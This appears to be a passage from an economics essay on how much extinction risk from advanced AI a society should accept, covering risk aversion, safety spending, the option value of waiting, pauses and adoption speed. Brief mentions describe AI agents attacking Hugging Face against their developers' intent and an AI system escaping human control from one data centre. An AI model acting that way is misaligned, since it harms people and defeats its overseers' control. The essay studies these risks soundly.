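AI's gains are harder to express in dollars. The $400 trillion figure used earlier for the value of advanced AI assumes that every extra dollar is equally valuable, but $1,000 helps someone living on $5,000 a year much more than it helps a millionaire. If AI makes everyone a millionaire, the last $1,000 each person gains will do little for them.

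Welfare therefore rises quickly with consumption at first and then more slowly. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 0, every dollar adds the same amount of welfare. At 1, which is called logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2, the dollar is worth a hundredth as much to that person, and utility is bounded, meaning that even infinite consumption can't lift welfare above a fixed ceiling.

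Jones gives death a value of 0 and a year of life at today's consumption a value of 6. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, welfare is then 6 + ln *c* under logarithmic utility and 7 − 1/*c* at a risk aversion of 2. Doubling everyone's consumption raises welfare to 6.69 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. Multiplying consumption by 100 raises welfare to 10.6 in the first case, but only to 6.99 in the second.

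A planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if the chance of survival times the new level of welfare is more than 6, the current level. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption raises welfare to 6.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. The table shows the limit for other gains.

| Consumption rises to | Every dollar counts equally | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
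|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times today's | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 times | 14% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 60% | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 94% | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

For a gain of 10 percent, the values in the four columns are nearly the same, so a dollar total is a reasonable guide to a single modest step in AI development. It becomes badly misleading when AI makes people many times richer, which is when the benefits look most likely to outweigh any risk.

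### A one-in-three chance of extinction

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries some chance of killing everyone. The planner decides how long to use it.

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and each additional year of AI raises consumption by a tenth. If people value a year of life at six times their consumption, the expected loss is 1 percent of six, or 0.06 times consumption. The gain of 0.10 is larger, so the planner continues. But as people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to their consumption. When that ratio reaches ten, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner stops.

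Under logarithmic utility, the ratio rises so slowly that the planner runs AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. At a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after two and a half years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

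The logarithmic result depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.10, so the planner never switches AI on. At 1.5 percent, the planner runs it for less than seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10 percent. Jones calls the figures of 1 and 2 percent made up and uses them only as illustrations, but he considers both plausible. On this model, people who agree about curvature could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to run AI for decades or not at all.

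### Longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

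| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, half the 14 percent in the earlier table. The figure is lower because ordinary growth in this model would eventually take people most of the way to the ceiling without AI and without endangering anyone.

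The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Apart from discounting (giving later years less weight), a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Jones describes deaths prevented and deaths from extinction as being in the same units. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may accept some risk of dying from AI in return for a cure, since either would kill them.

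Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but consumption kept growing by 2 percent a year, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 would still accept a risk of 26 percent. With 10 percent growth, cutting the death rate by just a tenth roughly doubles the limit, from 4.9 to almost 10 percent.

So the strongest argument for accepting a large risk depends on medical advances rather than wealth. It also depends on AI being the only way to get those advances, because Jones's model compares adopting AI now with never having it. The model leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has made AI less dangerous.

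### How much to spend on safety

A planner who has decided to build AI still has to decide how much to spend on making it safe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, which suggests that spending a similar amount on AI safety could be worthwhile.

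The comparison is loose, as Jones acknowledges, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 percent was exactly the right amount. The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, this value would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the money removed the risk.

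Nobody knows how much risk the money would remove, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, each with different values for the unknowns. The chance of extinction without any spending ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of that risk that spending could ever eliminate ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP eliminated between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrived ranged from 5 to 20 years. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

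| Assumption | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations in which the best spending is zero | Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People value only their own lives; risk of 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| They also value a future population as large as today's; same risk | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| They value only their own lives; risk of 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

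The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. At Jones's central values, including a 1 percent risk, the first dollar buys about $3 worth. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, it would buy about 30 cents' worth, so the best amount would be zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is large but nobody knows how to reduce it.

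Jones gave every value in each range the same probability, so the 33 percent and the 8 percent average both depend partly on where he chose to begin and end the ranges. The 33 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that safety spending is pointless. But the recommended amounts are far above what anyone spends. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson.

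The people in this model may be selfish, but they act together. Each pays the same share of income, and their combined spending lowers the risk for all of them. A selfish person acting alone would spend nothing, because even $5,000 spent on AI safety would hardly change their own chance of survival. The model therefore gives a reason for collective spending even if nobody cares about strangers.

Large benefits from AI don't weaken the reason to reduce extinction risk, because if AI makes people richer and healthier, their future lives become more valuable and they should pay more to protect those lives.

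### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer than Jones. They consider AI that can do every job better than people and takes over the most important decisions. In their main case, this AI raises annual growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. A planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 and an annual discount rate of 3 percent would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent under logarithmic utility and about 1 in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2.

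Jones's limit at a risk aversion of 2 is 4.9 percent, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, even though he assumes 10 percent growth and they assume 30 percent, which should justify taking more risk. The main reason is the value each model gives to a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and they assume that life at that minimum has no value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which is roughly what one would get by measuring consumption in dollars a year and assuming that a person can live on one dollar a year.

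People who are 47,000 times above subsistence are so close to the ceiling on welfare that more wealth is almost worthless to them. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $20 million, whereas US regulators' figure implies about $250,000. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. Using that value in Growiec and Prettner's calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much risk people would accept, although 16 percent is still far below the limit under logarithmic utility.

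Their estimates of what people would pay for safety are more robust. Under logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in that world grows by 30 percent a year. People who kept only an eighth of it would return to their starting level in about seven years and then keep getting richer. Using Jones's value for a year of life lowers the share given up only to about 80 percent.

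Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 percent and Jones's 8 percent measure different things. Growiec and Prettner calculate the most that people would pay to be certain of avoiding the danger. Jones calculates how much to spend when each additional dollar reduces the danger less than the one before and some of the danger may remain whatever anyone does.

### Science that creates dangers

The models so far mostly compare having AI with not having it. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether the world would gain from slightly faster science, which is closer to the question in the netting argument. He studies biology rather than AI because he wants to evaluate the work of academic institutions, and most AI research happens in companies.

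Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner. But it may also bring forward the time when terrorists can design new viruses, which begins what Clancy calls the "time of perils". Delaying this period also gives people more time to develop good defences, which might let the world avoid it altogether.

Clancy finds that if the new dangers can't end civilization, faster science is worthwhile as long as they kill less than about 0.15 percent of people a year, or 12 million people in today's population. He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which specialists debated long-term risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than the break-even number, so in this case the benefits of faster science far outweigh the expected harm.

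Extinction changes the result because the specialists and superforecasters disagree much more about it than about deaths in general. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, compared with a 20-fold difference for deaths in general. In one version of the model, the specialists' forecasts imply that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

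His result supports the netting argument for ordinary catastrophes, even ones that kill millions of people a year. For extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts one trusts and how much one values the future.

### Gains that households would refuse

In the netting argument, a patient's cure can offset a translator's lost career, even though nobody compensates the translator. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) shows that people who might lose from AI could reasonably reject it even if it makes the world much richer overall.

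In Chen's example, households receive 70 percent of all consumption, and the owners of AI companies receive the rest. Then a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can do, raises total consumption by 50 percent. Households have a 70 percent chance of ending up with everything, which would more than double their consumption. In the other 30 percent of cases, AI displaces so many workers that the households' share halves and their consumption falls by 25 percent.

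On average, households would gain 73 percent. But Chen assumes a risk aversion of 10, which makes the gamble as bad for them as a certain loss of 14 percent. They would give up 1 percent of their consumption forever to stop AI development. If they could buy shares in every AI company, they could guarantee themselves a 50 percent gain, and they would welcome AI. They can't, because founders and early investors hold many of the shares and some of the companies don't exist yet.

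An AI system wrote most of the paper. Chen warns in the preface that the general version of this result is incorrect as written, because it should have excluded the risk of extinction. Both the general result and the example hold once that risk is excluded.

A risk aversion of 10 is high, and in this example households with a risk aversion below about 5 would take the gamble. But households would refuse at a lower risk aversion if they could lose more. Chen also describes a larger singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but can leave households with half of what they had. At the same 70 percent odds of a good outcome, households with a risk aversion of 3 would reject it.

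Governments could solve this problem more easily than they could prevent extinction. After the larger singularity, a 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption instead of half of it, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. The total gain is large enough to compensate everyone, but households have reason to welcome it only if they expect the government to pay them.

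### Where the models disagree

Most of the evidence favours a risk aversion above 1. Growiec and Prettner cite several studies of how people save and work that support this. Clancy notes that rich countries have devoted a growing share of their spending and research to health, as one would expect if additional consumption becomes less valuable relative to additional life. But this evidence comes from choices between ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold increase. Growiec and Prettner also point out that the people who decide whether to build advanced AI may be unusually willing to take risks, in which case they could accept a gamble that most people would refuse.

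Even with bounded utility, life extension can justify a large risk. Growiec and Prettner leave life extension out of their main results, arguing that AI would probably add far more extinction risk than it could remove from sources such as asteroids and pandemics. That argument doesn't apply to Jones's model, in which the planner accepts the risk because AI would prevent ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease. Suppose one percentage point of Growiec and Prettner's 3 percent discount rate represents ordinary mortality. If AI halved that mortality, the tolerable risk in their model would rise from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent, even with their very high value for a year of life.

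Discounting the future less can either lower or raise the extinction risk a planner will accept. When Jones gives the future more weight, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 will accept a risk of only 3.1 percent in return for infinite consumption, down from 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because the planner puts great weight on the extra years of life. Part of that increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's life span would justify a risk of at most 50 percent.

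A high discount rate can also make guaranteed extinction look acceptable. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, the planner would build AI that was sure to kill everyone, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the years after that make up only 0.28 percent of the value of the future. At 0.2 percent, the planner would require a delay of more than 3,500 years.

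The models' results also depend on whose lives and incomes they include. Jones uses American consumption and an American value of life, but most people are poorer than the average American and have more to gain from growth. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would start using Jones's risky AI if the extinction risk was below 4 percent a year. The threshold is 1.7 percent for the average American and 0.8 percent for someone twice as rich. A planner who counted everyone in the world would therefore accept more risk than one who counted only Americans, provided the poor received their share of the gains.

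Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it leaves no survivors to rebuild, or because it prevents future generations from existing, should accept less risk than Jones's figures allow.

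## Why an irreversible loss does not simply subtract from a gain

Most of the models in the previous section treat AI as a choice between now and never. But a society can usually wait and decide later, and that option is worth more when a mistake would be permanent. Someone who only subtracts AI's expected losses from its expected gains may therefore approve a gamble that is worse than a short delay.

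People often call a loss "irreversible" when it cannot be undone, when it cannot be compensated, or when it leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. When a new dam floods a valley, the valley is gone for good, but the government can pay the villagers and engineers can build the next dam elsewhere. If a new drug kills a patient, nobody can compensate that patient, but doctors can stop prescribing the drug. Extinction is irreversible in all three senses, because it is permanent and leaves nobody to compensate or to learn from it.

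Most of the benefits that people give up by delaying AI have none of these properties. If a company gets a better accounting program a year late, it can still use the program from then on, a payment equal to the lost savings would make up for the delay, and everyone can keep learning in the meantime. (People who die waiting for a cure are an important exception.)

The year's savings are gone forever too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. An irreversible choice may remove options that people would want later, or it may destroy something so distinctive that other goods can't replace it.

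Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, but people can accept payment for a risk beforehand. If people value their lives at $1 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs each of them $1. The argument that AI's benefits offset its risk treats those benefits as the advance payment. Someone who gets no benefit from AI has received no payment, however large the benefits are for everyone else.

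### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about whether to preserve wilderness. A government that preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't undo the cutting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently showed that this asymmetry gives the government a reason to wait if it expects to learn more about what the forest is worth. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

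The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it yields benefits of 10 a year for two years. Otherwise it does permanent harm of 150. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3,

so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of testing would show whether the technology is safe. Society could then deploy it only if it was, and would collect one year of benefits instead of two. Waiting is worth

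0.9 × 10 = 9,

or three times as much as deploying now.

This result depends on the harm being permanent and the year of testing being informative. The table shows what happens when either condition changes.

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, and testing reveals any danger | 3 | 9 |
| Society can stop the harm early, at a cost of 15 | 16.5 | 9 |
| Harm is permanent, and testing reveals nothing | 3 | 0 |
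| Harm is permanent, and testing catches 60 percent of dangers | 3 | 3 |

If testing reveals nothing, society faces the same danger a year later with only one year of benefits left. Deploying then would be worth −6, so society would never deploy. Tests that catch only some dangers are worth waiting for if they catch more than 60 percent.

More generally, let *b* be one year's benefit, *p* the probability of disaster and *L* the loss. When testing reveals any danger, waiting is better if

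*pL* > (1 − *p*)*b*,

which means that the expected harm exceeds one year's expected benefit. The simple test compares the expected harm with both years' benefits. In the example, a technology with a risk between 6.3 and 11.8 percent therefore passes the simple test although society would do better to wait.

This example does not depend on anyone disliking risk. Henry proved that even risk-neutral planners make irreversible decisions too often if they replace an uncertain future value with its average. The average leaves out what the planner could do after learning the true value. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), one of the theory's founders admits having used this shortcut and concedes that it may seem irrational.

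Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value, and they measure it in two ways. In the example, learning is worth 9 to someone who has already decided to wait, because without it they would get nothing. But waiting is only 6 better than deploying now. The decision whether to wait should depend on the second measure. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures relate.

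The example also shows how the netting argument can go wrong, because deploying now can benefit other people on balance and still be worse for them than waiting. Suppose the developer collects 10 percent of the benefits and bears none of the harm. If it deploys now, other people get expected benefits of 16.2 and expected harm of 15, so they gain 1.2 on balance and, by the netting argument, there seems to be no reason for a tax. But if the developer waits, other people gain 8.1. Deploying early earns the developer an extra 0.9 and leaves everyone else 6.9 worse off.

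Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, or benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found exceptions when people can choose any amount of an investment. For example, a company that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product will sometimes buy more if it expects to learn the price before hiring workers. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that true exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that participants made less irreversible choices when they expected more information, as Henry predicted.

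The size of the effect varies. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. For them, the cost of committing to the clean-up immediately instead of learning more for a year was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for cleaner water. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

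### Dangers that emerge with time

If people learn about a technology's dangers simply as time passes, they should adopt it gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. In the paper's main example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of turning out to be harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to drop chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

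Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a future one, from 20 percent at the start to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as the estimate falls. The table shows the results of Acemoglu and Lensman's formula for two growth rates of the new technology, assuming the old one improves by 2 percent a year.

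| Years since the technology appeared | Best share of sectors using it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

A faster-improving technology should spread more quickly than a slower-improving one in the early years, but more slowly afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that can't switch back from a rapidly improving technology suffers rapidly growing harm.

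Delay also loses a smaller share of future income when growth is faster. At a discount rate of 4 percent, an income that grows by 2.6 percent a year is worth about 71 times its current annual level today, so missing the first year loses 1.4 percent of the total. If income grows by 3.8 percent a year, it is worth 500 times its current level, and missing the first year loses only 0.2 percent. Faster growth therefore gives people more reason to be careful not to ruin their future.

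The result reverses if the harm from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's benefits. Society would then keep using the technology after a disaster, and faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner. Andreessen's case for speed would fit this version of the model, but someone who fears a catastrophe that outweighs all of AI's benefits should prefer the first version.

Companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, companies in a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times the sector's output take only half of that damage into account, and companies in more dangerous sectors ignore an even larger share. With the slower-improving technology, 92 percent of sectors would have switched by year 30, although the best share at that point is 29 percent.

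The exact timetable in Acemoglu and Lensman's model deserves little weight. They assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. In the model, nobody should switch for about 18 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, or for about 9 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. A technology that was much better from the start would justify faster adoption. They also assume that people survive the disaster and that half of the affected sectors recover, so the model doesn't cover extinction. Finally, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same pace however few use the technology.

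### Dangers that emerge only through use

Some harms are hard to discover in a laboratory. Testers can check whether a tutoring program gives correct answers, but they may not discover that it discourages students from studying until schools have used it for years. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) shows that when harms are discovered through use, the need to learn about them can be a reason to adopt AI faster rather than to delay.

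Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year and may also do damage of 30 a year. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow it if the chance of harm was below one in three. But if a year of widespread use would reveal any harm, and people could then stop using AI, the regulator should allow it even at a 40 percent chance of harm. Society would expect to lose 2 in the first year but gain 6 in the second, when it would keep using AI only if AI had proved safe.

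The best choice is less extreme if people can't stop using AI once they start. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI in the first year. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a regulator who couldn't learn from AI's use would allow it everywhere, but one who could learn should limit it to 58 percent of the economy. At a 35 percent chance, the regulator who couldn't learn would ban AI, while the one who could learn should allow it in 46 percent of the economy.

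Gans compares these cases with learning in a laboratory. In the table, an optimist is a regulator who would allow AI even without learning anything, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people discover the harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for moderate pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

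Charlier reaches a similar conclusion about genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. If people can learn about the risks only by committing irreversibly, Henry's reason for holding back may no longer apply.

A small trial can sometimes provide the information without the full danger. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and treats a limited pilot as a third choice besides adopting and waiting. In the two-period example, suppose testing reveals nothing, but using the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year would reveal any danger. If both the benefits and the harm shrink to a tenth, the trial loses 0.6 on average and makes the second year worth 9, for a total of 8.4, compared with 3 from deploying fully now.

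But some harms don't shrink with the trial. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will harm roughly a tenth as many people if a tenth as many use it, but an AI system capable of escaping human control might do so from a single data centre, however few customers it had. If the trial carries the full expected harm of 15, its total value falls to −5.1, which is worse than doing nothing. Gans's argument is therefore strong for the harms he mainly discusses, such as misinformation and lost jobs, but weak for extinction.

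People can still learn about extinction risk from smaller failures. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems could do something dangerous that their developers hadn't intended, and people were able to study it afterwards. A society that never deployed AI systems would miss such warnings. But if the first serious failure could be fatal, people can't rely on a smaller one to warn them beforehand.

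### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In practice, people learn both from using AI and from waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can't undo that decision. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and it cares less about harm to others than the regulator would like.

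Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should work out how fast it would go itself, given what it knows, and forbid the company to go faster. The company pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit. As evidence arrives, the regulator adjusts how much further the company may go. This policy gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know what the company has learned or how selfish it is. The regulator will still want to follow the policy later, so it doesn't have to commit to it in advance.

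The limit works because a company that ignores part of the harm usually wants to develop AI too fast. If even that company chooses to go slower than the limit, it has probably learned something bad, and society benefits from its caution. A tax on development within the limit could make the company stop when the news was good.

An AI developer that collects 10 percent of the benefits and bears 0.02 percent of the losses fits the model's description of the company. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out the cost of research. Like the oven manufacturer, a real developer might stay below the speed limit because a useful project would earn it less than the research costs. A speed limit can't correct this, because it can only slow developers down.

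The best time to pause AI development depends on when a pause would be most informative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different points in development. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early findings would no longer apply to later systems. But pausing later leaves people less protected in the meantime, and the pause itself may be more dangerous because more powerful systems are already in use. If research is equally productive at every stage and its findings stay useful, the earliest pause is best.

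This helps explain why people who worry about the same danger can disagree about when to pause. Amodei, for instance, considered the models of 2023 too weak to justify slowing down. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because later models had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But a good outcome doesn't show that a gamble was wise, since the technology in the two-period example also turns out to be safe nine times out of ten.

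### When the worst outcomes dominate

The calculations so far have used a known probability and a known loss. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes can dominate an expected-value calculation when people know little about how likely they are. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, depends on how quickly catastrophes become rarer as they get larger.

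In the table, the smallest catastrophe costs $1 trillion and has a 10 percent chance of happening. In the thin-tailed case, a catastrophe ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. In the fat-tailed case, it is only five times less likely. (Dollar amounts are in trillions.)

| Loss | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
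| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.00001 | 0.016% | 1.6 |

Everything beyond the first two rows is negligible if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, more than half of the $3.1 trillion total comes from the last row. The loss in that row is slightly larger than the $8 quadrillion used earlier for extinction. If the losses kept growing in the same way forever, the total would be infinite.

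Weitzman thought that tails are often fat because people have seen few catastrophes and can't rule out that the world is more dangerous than it has seemed. He also used a standard measure of welfare in which the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The earlier formula for a risk aversion of 2, 7 − 1/*c*, has this property. It puts welfare at 6 today, at −93 if people have a hundredth of today's consumption, and at −9,993 if they have a ten-thousandth. Even a tiny chance of extreme poverty could then outweigh any ordinary benefit.

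Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss of welfare has no limit. Extinction doesn't meet the second condition if one counts only people now alive. Jones gives death a value of zero, so each person would lose 6 units of welfare in an extinction. That loss is very large but finite, so one can still compare it with a benefit.

Weitzman accepted that a real calculation needs some limit on the size of the loss, but argued that the answer depends heavily on the limit chosen. In the fat-tailed example, raising the limit tenfold would double the expected loss. Future generations make the limit especially hard to choose. If a trillion people could live in the future and each counted as much as someone alive today, the loss from extinction would be 126 times as large as if only people alive today counted. The highest risk that other people should accept for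 the $100 billion project described earlier would then fall from 1 in 89,000 to about 1 in 11 million.

Discounting can instead give those people almost no weight, which is also hard to accept. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, according to the speech published by the Australian Treasury.

Benefits can have fat tails too. If AI could prevent some other extinction, the same trillion future people would count as a benefit of AI. Anyone who lets unlimited losses settle the question must explain why unlimited gains don't settle it the other way. If both the losses and the gains are infinite, their difference has no definite value, and the argument supports neither speeding up AI nor delaying it.

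### What expected value can include

Ordinary expected-value reasoning can account for much of the reason to treat irreversible losses differently. According to the OECD chapter, option value isn't an extra benefit to add to the others. In the two-period example, the 9 from waiting is itself an expected value, and the simple test gives the wrong answer only because it leaves out the option to wait.

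The earlier comparison between building advanced AI quickly and building the same AI a year later favours the delay if the extra year removes the risk, even without a special rule for irreversible losses.

An expected value calculation can also account for extinction being permanent. The Australian Treasury speech gives a formula that multiplies the welfare of each future year by 1 if humanity still exists and by 0 if it doesn't. A recession lowers welfare for a few years, but extinction reduces the welfare counted for every later year to zero. The speech calls this a difference in structure as well as in scale. The formula still produces an expected value, which one can compare with the value of any other choice.

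An assessment of extinction risk has to count everything extinction would take away, including the chance to make later decisions. A society that takes a hundred gambles, each with a 1 percent risk of extinction, has only a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. If it judges each gamble by the people and income at stake that year, it may approve every one, because it ignores that losing the first would also destroy the gains from the other ninety-nine.

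Sunstein's second meaning of irreversibility is harder to include, because some people think nothing could make up for the end of humanity. Taken literally, this would mean refusing a cure for every disease if the cure added a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, and few people would refuse it. A more moderate view is that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A larger *L* can express that view, although people will disagree about how much larger.

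The end of learning also creates a practical problem that a larger *L* doesn't solve. An insurer that sets the price of flood cover too low will pay out too much, notice the mistake and raise the price. A society that underestimates the risk of extinction may see nothing wrong for decades and then have no chance to correct its estimate. Surviving another year is weak evidence of safety when the suspected danger is small. A society with a 1 percent annual risk has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years, and if it does, its record will look the same as that of a society with no risk.

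## What is lost irreversibly by delay

Delay causes permanent losses too. About 56 million people, or 0.7 percent of the world's population, die each year. If advanced AI would have cured some of them, nobody can compensate those people for a year's delay.

The earlier estimate of what a year's delay costs counted only $12 trillion of lost income. At $1 million a life, these 56 million deaths add $56 trillion. If AI would have prevented all of them, a one-year delay must lower the chance of extinction by 0.85 percentage points to be worthwhile, rather than 0.15.

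### The 0.7 percent break-even

In their April 2024 exchange under Tabarrok's post, Barnett and Kokotajlo counted only deaths. A one-year pause loses the 0.7 percent of people who die while waiting, and extinction kills everyone. The pause therefore saves more people now alive than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for people who mainly want to help those now alive, and thought that a pause around the arrival of human-level AI would exceed it.

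More exactly, let *m* be the share of people who die in a year and *p* the chance of catastrophe without a pause. Deploying AI now saves a share 1 − *p* of the people alive today. Deploying it a year later, with the risk lower by Δ, saves (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + Δ). The two are equal when

Δ = *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*).

To break even, the pause has to lower the risk by 0.63 percentage points if the risk is 10 percent, but by only 0.35 points if it is 50 percent, because half the time nobody would have survived to receive the cures.

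The round figure of 0.7 also assumes that AI would prevent every death, that a pause would delay all the cures by a full year, and that every death is equally bad. The table varies these assumptions and the length of the pause.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.7 points |
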